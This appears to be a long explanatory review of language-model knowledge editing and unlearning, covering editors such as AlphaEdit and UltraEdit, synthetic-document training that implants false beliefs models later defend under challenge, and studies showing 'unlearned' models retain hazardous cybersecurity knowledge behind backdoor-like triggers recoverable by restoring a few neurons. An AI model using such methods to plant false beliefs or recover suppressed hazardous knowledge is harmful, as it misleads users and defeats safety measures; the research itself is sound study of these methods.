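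The AlphaEdit paper tests the method with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy and 94.2% generalisation, compared with about 65% on both for MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was already 98.6%, which left little room for improvement. Editing with AlphaEdit still lowered specificity on Llama 3 from 89.5% to 67.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preserved knowledge stays unchanged. The neighbouring facts in the test evidently have keys that overlap with the directions AlphaEdit treats as free to change.

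Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and then made more edits. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to between 48% and 49% on all four models they tried, which is no better than chance because the test only compares the probabilities of two answers. They suspect that the edits use up the free directions in the null space. But by 10,000 edits efficacy had risen again to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B, which should not happen if the null space were full. They could not explain the recovery and do not rule out a fault in the evaluation.

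AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 at only 2,000 edits. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which may break the assumption that a change to the matrix produces a proportional change in the hidden state. More worryingly, the edited models wrote incoherent text even where the standard scores were excellent. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or a bug in the published code caused this.

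### Half a million edits

The editors that still work after the longest sequences of edits don't explicitly protect the old keys. For each edit, *UltraEdit*, by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), collects the input to the matrix and the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output, which gives the direction in which that output should change. It therefore needs neither a subject token nor a search for a value. It standardizes both vectors by subtracting a running mean over all edits so far and dividing by a running standard deviation. The update again comes from least squares, using MEMIT's formula with the rescaled gradients in place of R and the identity matrix in place of C.

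Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied why the standardization matters so much. The gradients of different edits share a component, so without correction each edit would push the weights in the same direction again. Subtracting the mean leaves the part specific to each fact, so successive updates are close to perpendicular and interfere less. The estimate of the mean also improves with more edits, which explains why later edits worked better if the model had gone through the earlier ones than if editing began halfway. The mathematical argument assumes that the gradients stabilize as edits accumulate, and the researchers' measurements are consistent with that.

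Their own editor, StableEdit, begins with some warm-up edits and corrects for both the scale of the gradient's entries and the correlations between them. They compared it with other methods on a stream of 20,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100. On GPT-J, StableEdit had 82.1% efficacy, UltraEdit 78.0% and AlphaEdit 50.2%. MEMIT scored zero, although it had earlier stored 10,000 facts from the same dataset in the same model in a single batch, with 96.7% efficacy. AlphaEdit scored 86.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but zero on Mistral-7B, so a good result on one model is little evidence that an editor will work on another.

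Only UltraEdit and StableEdit remained in the comparison at 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of changes to Wikidata. StableEdit's efficacy was between 71% and 75% on GPT-J, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a few points ahead of UltraEdit. Both teams also ran sequences of 2 million edits, far more than the 1,400 that broke MEMIT.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity rose from 38.9% before editing to 53.8% after the 500,000 edits, even though editing is not supposed to improve answers to unrelated questions. Most likely, the model also learned from the edits how answers in this dataset usually look, which would also inflate the efficacy score.

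Another editor, RLSEdit, keeps MEMIT's soft trade-off but adds penalties for moving too far from the original weights. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), which introduced it, reports stable results up to 10,000 edits on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Keeping new facts outside the weights

Another way to prevent damage is to leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a codebook to a layer. The codebook is a list of keys, each with a replacement value that the model uses when its current activation is close to that key. WISE, by Wang and colleagues, stores edited facts in a side memory, and a router selects either the side memory or the original weights for each input.

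Yang and colleagues found that, after 1,000 edits with GRACE, the models they tested answered unrelated questions exactly as before. WISE was less successful, perhaps because its router sometimes sends the wrong questions to the side memory. Both designs add computation because every input has to pass through the memory. Gu and colleagues add that memory-based editors typically need one entry per edit, so storage grows with the number of facts. *HoReN* (2026), which proposes a newer editor of this kind, stresses that the routing rule must still tell entries apart when many similar ones have accumulated. The old answer also remains in the weights, which hardly matters for an update but would defeat the purpose of a deletion.

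GRACE's more serious weakness is that the model seldom uses the new fact. Even with generous scoring, putting ordinary task instructions before the question cut GRACE's success on single edits to Llama-3-8B from 99.8% to 41.2%, presumably because the activation was no longer close enough to the stored key.

### Scoring answers that the model writes itself

Most editing research scores answers by teacher forcing. If the inserted answer is "a giant soccer ball", the test supplies "a giant soccer" and checks whether the model predicts "ball" next, regardless of what the model would have written by itself. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't score anything the model would add after that.

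Yang and colleagues evaluated editing under conditions closer to normal use. They added instructions to the prompt, let the model generate freely until it stopped, and had another language model judge the result. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and they edited the model to correct its answers to questions it had got wrong. For single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, average success over six methods was 38.5%, compared with the roughly 96% that earlier evaluations had suggested. ROME got 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. Success also fell steeply on zsRE and CounterFact under the new evaluation, so QAEdit's unfamiliar questions were not the main cause of the drop.

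Cutting answers off at the length of the correct answer usually inflated scores more than teacher forcing did, although discussions of this result mostly blame teacher forcing. With plain prompts on Llama-3-8B, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model continue past the length of the correct answer lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", or gave a correct date for the end of April Fools' Day and then contradicted it.

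In these failures, the edit stored the fact but damaged the model's ability to stop, so the model gave the right answer first and then kept generating text. This is still a real problem for anyone using the model. Instructions in the prompt helped it stop but made the answer itself less reliable.

Sequential editing was far less successful. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, average success on QAEdit was about 9%, and MEMIT scored 0.2% or below on all three models. A form of fine-tuning did best by a wide margin, at 40.5%, but it badly damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions.

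### Insertion at scale in late 2026

The newest editor tested this way is GLIME, described in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026). It essentially fine-tunes five MLP layers, with safeguards. While learning each new fact, the model also trains on a few earlier edits and learns to prefer the better of two responses to unrelated prompts. A projection keeps each update perpendicular to the main directions of past updates.

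They applied about 3,000 edits, one by one, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The percentages below come from MQuAKE, a dataset of changed facts, and the last two columns use free generation:

| Method | Edited prompt, teacher forcing | Edited prompt, free generation | Rephrased prompt | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 37.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 | 51.4 | 20.9 |
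| WISE | 47.9 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 12.1 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 71.4 |
| MEMIT | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

AlphaEdit scores almost as high as GLIME under teacher forcing but more than 20 points lower when the model has to write the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning of a few layers scored only 3.5% on the edited prompt in the same test, so most of GLIME's advantage over it comes from GLIME's safeguards. However, GLIME's score on unrelated questions is only about half of GRACE's. GLIME's free-generation score for the edited prompts was lower on zsRE, at 67.0%.

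Editing methods can now write hundreds of thousands of facts into a model of about 8 billion parameters, one batch after another, without destroying it. We are much less certain how many of those facts the model would state in an ordinary conversation. Jung and colleagues did not include UltraEdit or StableEdit in their comparison, and testing those two with free generation after 500,000 edits would tell us more than increasing the number of edits again. The 2026 sequential tests described here also stop at models of 8 billion parameters, whereas MEMIT edited a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022.

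## Whether an inserted fact works like knowledge

An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris may only make the model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". A better edit would also produce the new answer when someone rephrases the question, asks it in the middle of a conversation or mentions Seattle first. Ideally, the model would also reason from the new location, for example by advising a visitor to bring euros. The usual efficacy and generalisation scores cover only the edited prompt and a few rephrasings, and editors such as ROME and MEMIT do much worse on harder tests. Training on thousands of generated documents comes closer to giving the model a belief, but it takes more compute and can damage the model in other ways.

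### Ripple effects

Moving the tower should change other facts too, such as its country and the language on its signs. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call these changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 5,000 edits, each with questions about facts at most two steps from the edited one.

One edit adds the claim that Nicholas Carminowe is a sibling of the musician Prince. Afterwards, the model should name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It should also list Carminowe when asked for the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Two further tests check that the model still names Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling and still gives the same answer for his mother.

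Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the edited fact but failed most of the tests of its consequences. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged scored best, but still left a lot of room for improvement. Later papers differ on which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the two-step questions, whereas *ChainEdit* (2025) finds that they do worst on logical generalisation, which includes the test with Carminowe's sibling.

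Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, built a much larger benchmark, with 311,000 entries from 25 domains of Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each edited triple, they sampled a chain of linked facts and had a language model turn it into a question. If the chain contains the whole triple, the answer should reflect the edit. If it contains only part of the triple, or none of it, the answer should stay the same. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

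| Method | Edited prompt | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

The unedited model scores above zero because the inserted facts are true and it could already recall or guess some of them. ROME raised the score on the edited prompt by 32 points but did not improve the score on related questions. On GPT-J, however, it raised the score on related questions from 33.0% to 45.3%.

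IKE and SERAC, the two methods with the highest scores on related questions, do not change the original weights. IKE puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, and SERAC sends relevant questions to a second model that answers from the edit. Both also changed more answers to unrelated questions than the other methods did.

### Several steps, and the same fact in reverse

A question such as "What is the official language of the country where the Space Needle stands?" requires the model to combine the edited fact with others it already knows. Zhong and colleagues designed the dataset used in the GLIME comparison for questions like this, and introduced it in *MQuAKE* (2023). *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes one part of the dataset as having 1,000 cases each of two, three and four steps, and another as having 1,868 real updates,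 mostly with two-step questions. Every case asks its question in three wordings.

On the real updates, every method except fine-tuning made GPT-J recall the edited facts almost perfectly. But accuracy on the multi-step questions fell well below the unedited model's, and fell further when the researchers inserted more facts at once. Asking the model to write out its intermediate steps helped a lot.

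A possible reason is that ROME and MEMIT edits work at the subject's name, but a question about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" never names the Space Needle. The model has to work out which tower it is, and by then the computation may already have passed the edited layers. If the model first writes "That tower is the Space Needle", the name is in the text and the edit can take effect.

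Reversing a fact causes a similar difficulty. The MEMIT paper notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The first edit stores a value under the key for Tim Cook, but a question about Apple's CEO produces the key for Apple. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 in one comparison. This helps keep edits specific, but it also means that an edit to Tim Cook can hardly change the model's answers about Apple.

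UniEdit also includes reversal questions. Chen and colleagues found that most editors did worse when a question combined several difficulties, such as a reversed relation, an alias and more than one step.

### Statements and questions

A model can fail to answer even a direct question about an inserted fact if the edit used a statement. Liu and colleagues studied this problem for several facts about one subject, such as the Space Needle's new roof and its new chief executive. These facts have nearly the same key, so MEMIT-Merge, an editor designed for this case, searches for a single value that encodes all of them.

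Models edited in this way recalled the facts when the prompt was a statement in the original form, but often failed when it was a question or an instruction. On instruction-style prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 22.4% of the time before editing, 35.9% after MEMIT and 34.3% after AlphaEdit. MEMIT-Merge raised this to 75.1%.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and a statement about the same subject gave similar keys, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. But the inverse covariance in the update formula magnifies differences along rare directions, so changing the form of the prompt moved the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average. The new answer became unreliable once the shared value shifted by more than about 23.3.

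A value that carried one isolated fact could tolerate a shift of about 92.9, so the shift should affect single edits much less. Replacing the covariance with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4. RoSE, the editor that Liu and colleagues propose, makes this replacement and also learns the value from several forms of prompt. It raised the score on Llama to 87.3%, with almost no loss on unrelated facts. The covariance term that protects old facts may therefore make new ones harder to recall.

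### The old answer survives an update

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe "superficial editing", in which the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one in certain contexts. In their example, ROME edits Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but it answers "Joe Biden" again if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president.

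Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of prefix on facts from CounterFact: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. AlphaEdit scored 100% for efficacy, yet the old answer came back in 72.5% of the tests with a Wikipedia summary, compared with 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. With the question as a prefix, the rates for all three methods were between 34% and 39%. The test set was built by selecting cases in which the old answer had returned, so these are not failure rates for edits in general.

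To find out where the old answer came from, they ran the edited model with and without the prefix and swapped hidden states between the two runs, much as in causal tracing. In the earlier layers, the prefix weakened the new answer at the last token of the subject, but the old answer did not build up there. It came mainly from attention heads in later layers, which added information about it at the end of the prompt. The MLP layers tended to lower the old answer's probability. ROME and MEMIT edit only MLP layers, so they do not change the weights of these attention heads.

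All the prefixes mention the old answer, so the model may partly be copying from the prompt. The tests also don't show that someone who doesn't already know the old answer could extract it. But the results fit what we'd expect from the editing formulas, since ROME doesn't change the other weights that support "Seattle".

An update therefore does not delete what it replaces, and often it shouldn't. When the Space Needle gets a new chief executive, the model should still be able to name the previous one. But if the old answer is somebody's home address, making a different address more likely is a poor substitute for removing it.

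### Training on documents that presuppose the fact

Synthetic document finetuning tries to teach a model a new fact the way people usually learn facts. People learn where a famous tower is from travel guides, news stories and jokes that mostly take its location for granted, rarely from one sentence repeated many times. A language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where the new fact is true, and the target model trains on them by predicting the next token, as in its original training.

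Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They began each insertion with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. The description settles some questions that a bare triple leaves open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, it could specify whether the length of a year would change.

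From this description, a language model came up with ideas for papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents, then wrote and revised the documents. The target model trained on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each document began with a short tag that the target model did not have to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, it kept mentioning the new fact when answering unrelated questions. Generating the documents for one fact cost roughly $16 to $80, depending on the model that wrote them.

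For the prompting method, the researchers had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the one that worked best. AlphaEdit takes short triples and cannot insert a description of several paragraphs, so the researchers split the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each one as an edit.

### How deeply does the model believe it?

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts in four groups of decreasing plausibility:

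- events after the model's training data end, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025;
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

They judged belief by whether the model uses the fact, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true facts. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test whether the model used it, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They used another model to classify each response as fitting the false fact or the true one, and left out ambiguous responses.

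Prompting and document training both passed these tests for most facts, but AlphaEdit did not. It often inserted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit was designed for compact triples, but it suggests that making many separate edits does not produce a connected belief.

Prompting also often failed when the researchers challenged the implanted fact. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the error in a text that agreed with the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Models given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up, whereas those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Giving Qwen3-32B more time to reason made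 almost no difference.

They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes classified most implanted facts as true and the answers they replaced as false, whether the facts had been implanted by prompting or by training on documents. Passing this test is weak evidence of belief, because prompted models passed it and still dropped their implanted facts easily.

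A stricter test, on Llama 3.1 8B, used probes to search for any single direction that separated implanted false facts from true statements. When the facts were implanted by training on synthetic documents, the probes missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. They detected most of the others. The model may still have believed the detected facts, because the probes may have been responding to words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

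The egregious facts were the hardest to insert. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it. Training generally worked better for false facts that the original model rated as more probable, with r² near 0.6 on most measures. On this evidence, the soccer ball on the Space Needle's roof should be easy to insert, and the tower's move to Paris harder, because so much text places it in Seattle.

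The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues still generated 40,000 documents but used fewer distinct prompts, the model answered direct questions about as well as before but did much worse on tasks where the fact was only indirectly relevant. ROME learns its value from one sentence with different random prefixes, which may be why its edits rarely affect such tasks.

A model can still retrieve the old answer even after a new belief has been deeply implanted. While reasoning about cakes, Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F was common advice, then gave the implanted answer of 450°F. A probe that classifies the old belief as false is also evidence that the model still represents it.

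### Side effects, and a version without retraining

Companies usually train a base model on text, then post-train it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Researchers mostly train the finished assistant on synthetic documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that this can make the model worse at telling what is real in general, an effect they call reality drift. In one set of experiments, they trained Qwen3-14B on documents meant to give it unusual behaviours, and the probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

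Their remedy, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting weight change to the finished assistant. They also compared the two approaches on five false claims:

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Capability | Real minus made-up | Firmness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents applied to the assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
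| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The third score column is the average probability the model assigns to real things being real, minus the average it assigns to made-up things being real. The last column measures how decisively the model prefers one item to another. Grafting implanted the claims a little less strongly but avoided nearly all the loss of capability. The weaker belief doesn't explain the smaller loss, because ordinary document training had already cut capability to 66.3 when its belief score was only 84.2.

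In the experiments on unusual behaviours, starting each document with a tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used also removed much of the reality drift, but it weakened the intended behaviour.

Another drawback is that each set of facts needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. In the training data, each document came after a field stating the fact that the document presupposed. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training, and counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

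Qwen3-8B's success rate on simple questions rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the rate may be lower for facts from other sources. The model's belief in the inserted facts was also weaker under pressure than after ordinary document training. Facts about events after the model's cutoff are among the easiest to implant with ordinary document training, but they did worse with this method, apparently because the model knew nothing about those events and so attributed the facts to the prompt.

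This method does not produce a lasting change in what the model believes about a particular fact. Sutradhar and Roger chose a learning rate at which the model adopted a false fact only when the field contained it. When they left the field out, the model was no more likely to assert the false fact than before training.

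## What it means to delete a fact

A deletion has to do more than an update, which can leave the old answer in the model. Whether a deletion has worked depends on what it was meant to achieve. Researchers use three standards, which are easy to confuse because the same model can meet one and fail another. Most tests check only the weakest standard, that the model no longer states the fact.

### Silence, irrecoverability and equivalence

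Let θ′ stand for the model's weights after the deletion, and let the deleted fact be that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

Silence means that the model no longer states the fact. For every prompt q in a chosen set Q,

P(the model states "Seattle" | q, θ′) ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The result depends heavily on Q. A model could pass on ten direct questions and still mention Seattle in a poem about the tower.

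Irrecoverability means that nobody can get the fact out of the weights. An attacker may write any prompt, read the activations or retrain the model, within some budget. For every such procedure A,

P(A recovers "Seattle" from θ′) ≤ P(a guess without the model is right) + ε

The definition allows for guessing because an attacker could name the right city by luck. An experiment can show that a fact is still recoverable, but it can't fully confirm that the fact is irrecoverable, because no experiment can try every procedure.

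Equivalence means that the model matches the retrained model. Training involves some randomness, so the strict version compares probability distributions over weights:

distribution of θ′ = distribution of θ(retrained)

A weaker version compares only the two models' outputs. A model could pass that one and still hold the fact in its weights.

Irrecoverability implies silence, except for lucky guesses, because prompting the model to state the fact is one way of recovering it. Equivalence implies neither, because even a model retrained without any sentence that gives the tower's location could still infer it from facts about the World's Fair. In experiments on large encyclopedic datasets, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related facts supported this kind of inference even when the target triple seemed to be gone, and that related facts the model held with low confidence could be enough.

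Whether such an inference counts as a failure depends on who asked for the deletion. It would be a failure for someone hiding from a stalker, but not for a newspaper that wanted its articles taken out of the training data.

### Four models that stop giving the answer

The usual test of whether hazardous knowledge has been deleted is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are safe to publish and serve as a proxy for knowledge that is too dangerous to publish. According to TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge*, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI paid experts $200,000 for their work on it.

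When the test came out in March 2024, Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, told TIME that a system with a low enough score was "very likely" safe. That inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained to do badly on such questions, but much weaker for an unlearned model, which can get a low score in several ways.

A model that answers "I don't know" when asked where the Space Needle is meets the standard of silence on the questions it declines, but its weights may still hold the fact unchanged. It matches a model retrained without the fact only if that model would also decline. The retrained model might plausibly decline a question about an obscure private person, but it would probably guess where a famous tower stands. Declining to locate one landmark while readily locating all the others also reveals which fact somebody wanted to delete.

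A model that answers "Portland" is also silent about the true answer. As with the updates described earlier, the old answer may return in other contexts, so the false answer is weak evidence of irrecoverability. Equivalence depends on which false answer the model gives and how confidently. Models that lack a fact often give a plausible answer anyway. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that one model used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. A retrained model might make a similar mistake about the tower, but it probably wouldn't be 98% sure of Portland.

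A model that outputs gibberish also counts as silent, but it fails equivalence because retraining would have produced a model that writes normally. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) scores any answer without a readable choice at 25%, the result of random guessing among four options. A model that outputs gibberish therefore gets the same score as one that writes normally but doesn't know the answer. The paper found that badly formatted answers explained the low accuracy of some unlearned models.

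The last case is a model that scores well below chance. Suppose it gets 5% on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Random guessing would almost always score within three points of 25%, so the model's choices must depend on information about which answers are right. Guessing among the three options the model did not choose would raise the score to about 32%. If a model always ranked the right answer last, choosing its last-ranked option would score 100%.

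Small shortfalls can have an innocent cause, since some questions have tempting wrong answers that a model with a little knowledge of the subject may choose. The target is the score the retrained model would get, which need not be exactly 25%, so pushing the score as low as possible is a mistake.

| The model's behaviour | Silence | Irrecoverability | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Yes, where it declines | Unknown | Only if the retrained model would decline |
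| A false answer | Yes | Unknown | Only if the retrained model would err in the same way |
| Gibberish | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Far below chance | Yes | No, if it avoids right answers systematically | No, unless the questions mislead the retrained model equally |

### Removal and suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, divide unlearning into removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training examples on the weights, in the simplest case by training a new model without them. Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in the outputs, for example through filters placed around a model, further training or model editing. On this account, using ROME or MEMIT to delete a fact would be suppression. Bogen and colleagues think suppression arguably isn't unlearning and has more in common with alignment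 techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers want.

Suppression and removal cannot replace each other, because suppression leaves the influence of the data in the weights, and removal cannot stop a model from inferring information that was not in its training data. For example, if a developer removed one person's medical data but kept the data of many similar people, the model might still correctly infer that person's state of health when a user supplied their address and other details. Similarly, the developers of CommonCanvas, an image model, trained it without unlicensed, copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still generate him, apparently because he appears in people's personal photographs.

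Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because retraining can only remove what someone can find in the training data. Someone also has to decide which material counts, as with Harry Potter, and different decisions produce different retrained models. Equivalence to a retrained model is therefore less exact than its equation suggests.

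Removing a fact in this sense means making the model equivalent to one that never learned it, while suppressing a fact means keeping the model from stating it. Neither is directly intended to make the fact impossible to recover, which is what people worried about bioweapons or a leaked address usually want.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, add a level between the two, at which a method weakens the model's internal representation of the knowledge without eliminating it. They reserve "true forgetting" for cases where the resulting model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. None of the three families of methods they reviewed achieves this, including those that edit a small part of the model. They conclude that the standard benchmarks, including WMDP, measure suppression well but can't certify removal.

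### The relearning test

An unlearned model may score low on the facts it was supposed to lose because the knowledge is gone or because the model has merely stopped using it. To find out which, Deeb and Roger proposed in October 2024 to retrain the model on some of those facts and then test it on others.

Suppose a developer has deleted the locations of 100 towers. A tester then trains the model on the true locations of 80 of them and tests it on the other 20. The Eiffel Tower's location gives no clue to the CN Tower's, so if the model gets the 20 right, the information must still have been in its weights. This test also works in all four of the difficult cases above, because training on the 80 teaches the model to answer properly again, whether it had been refusing, giving false answers, producing nonsense or avoiding the correct answer.

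Retraining restored accuracy on the held-out facts to 88% of its level before unlearning when models had learned the facts in pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of text. These facts included answers to WMDP and general exam questions, and the years of events. No technique that Deeb and Roger tried came close to halving the accuracy after retraining, even at settings strong enough to start damaging the model.

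The outcome was different for their fourth dataset, which consisted of random birthdays for made-up names that they had added to the model by fine-tuning. In the first version, some names mistakenly appeared twice with different dates. After they corrected this, the relearning test recovered nothing, so unlearning does seem to have removed the birthdays from the weights. To check the test, they also trained the birthdays into one group of layers and tried to unlearn them by changing only other layers. The test did recover the birthdays in that case, as it should have, because the layers that stored them had not changed.

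The results for birthdays suggest that removal is possible in principle, but also that invented facts from fine-tuning may be much easier to delete than facts from pretraining. A random birthday is unconnected to the other facts in the model, and it was also added late, in a short period of training. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

If the facts really are independent, training on some of them can't supply the content of the others, so any that return must still have been in the model. The test might be too strict if a deletion can leave a gap that a little training on related facts fills in, but such a deletion would offer little protection anyway. A more serious weakness is that passing the test is only moderate evidence of removal, because a developer could make a model resist this kind of retraining without removing the facts.

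Better methods may also lower the 88%. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning should avoid changing representations that many different texts share. Their method finds the directions common across activations and gradients and removes them before computing the update, so the update acts mainly on what is specific to the target facts. They report that the method unlearns robustly without disrupting the model's general performance.

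### Where 23 unlearned models kept their answers

The relearning test examines only a model's behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a second study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of 23 public versions of models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that accuracy on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, had fallen towards chance while general performance held up.

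That result came from asking the models to choose A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

They found two ways in which unlearning had hidden the knowledge. The methods with the best scores on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times as active on such text as before, but stayed weak on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the computation of the answer. The model then seems ignorant about hacking but normal otherwise, which earns it a high score on the standard test.

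The other group contained NPO, SimNPO, TAR and gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text. With these methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it shortly before the output. 凤凰网 reports that neurons already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to hundreds of times as active with TAR. The damage therefore affected ordinary text as well.

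Partly reversing the unlearning gave the strongest evidence that the answers were still there. In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. In their companion study, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact, for 15 of the 18 facts they tried. If unlearning had removed what produced each answer, restoring so few neurons should not have brought back several answers at once.

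They ran a similar check on two methods, K-FADE and CUT, where unlearning had pushed the model's activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Cancelling that push raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Ranking answers by probability can therefore miss knowledge too, so 14 may be an undercount. Ranking could also overstate knowledge, because a model that knew nothing about hacking might rank some right answers first only because they read more plausibly than the others.

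Most of these models meet the standard of silence, at least on multiple-choice questions, but fail irrecoverability. Equivalence is harder to judge because the benchmark has unlearning methods train on a particular collection of texts, and other texts may teach many of the same facts. A model retrained without that collection might still answer many of the questions, in which case a score of 25% would be lower than equivalence requires.

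According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think a method that really erased dangerous information might not do well on current tests, because that information is connected to other subjects inside the model. They suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the data chosen for removal, and they suggest keeping hazardous information separate as soon as training starts. They did not test whether any of the 23 models could help somebody carry out an attack.

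### Forgetting two invented authors

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses invented facts, so researchers know which texts contain them. It consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to make it forget some authors and remember the rest. Retraining takes little compute at this scale, so they can compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors.

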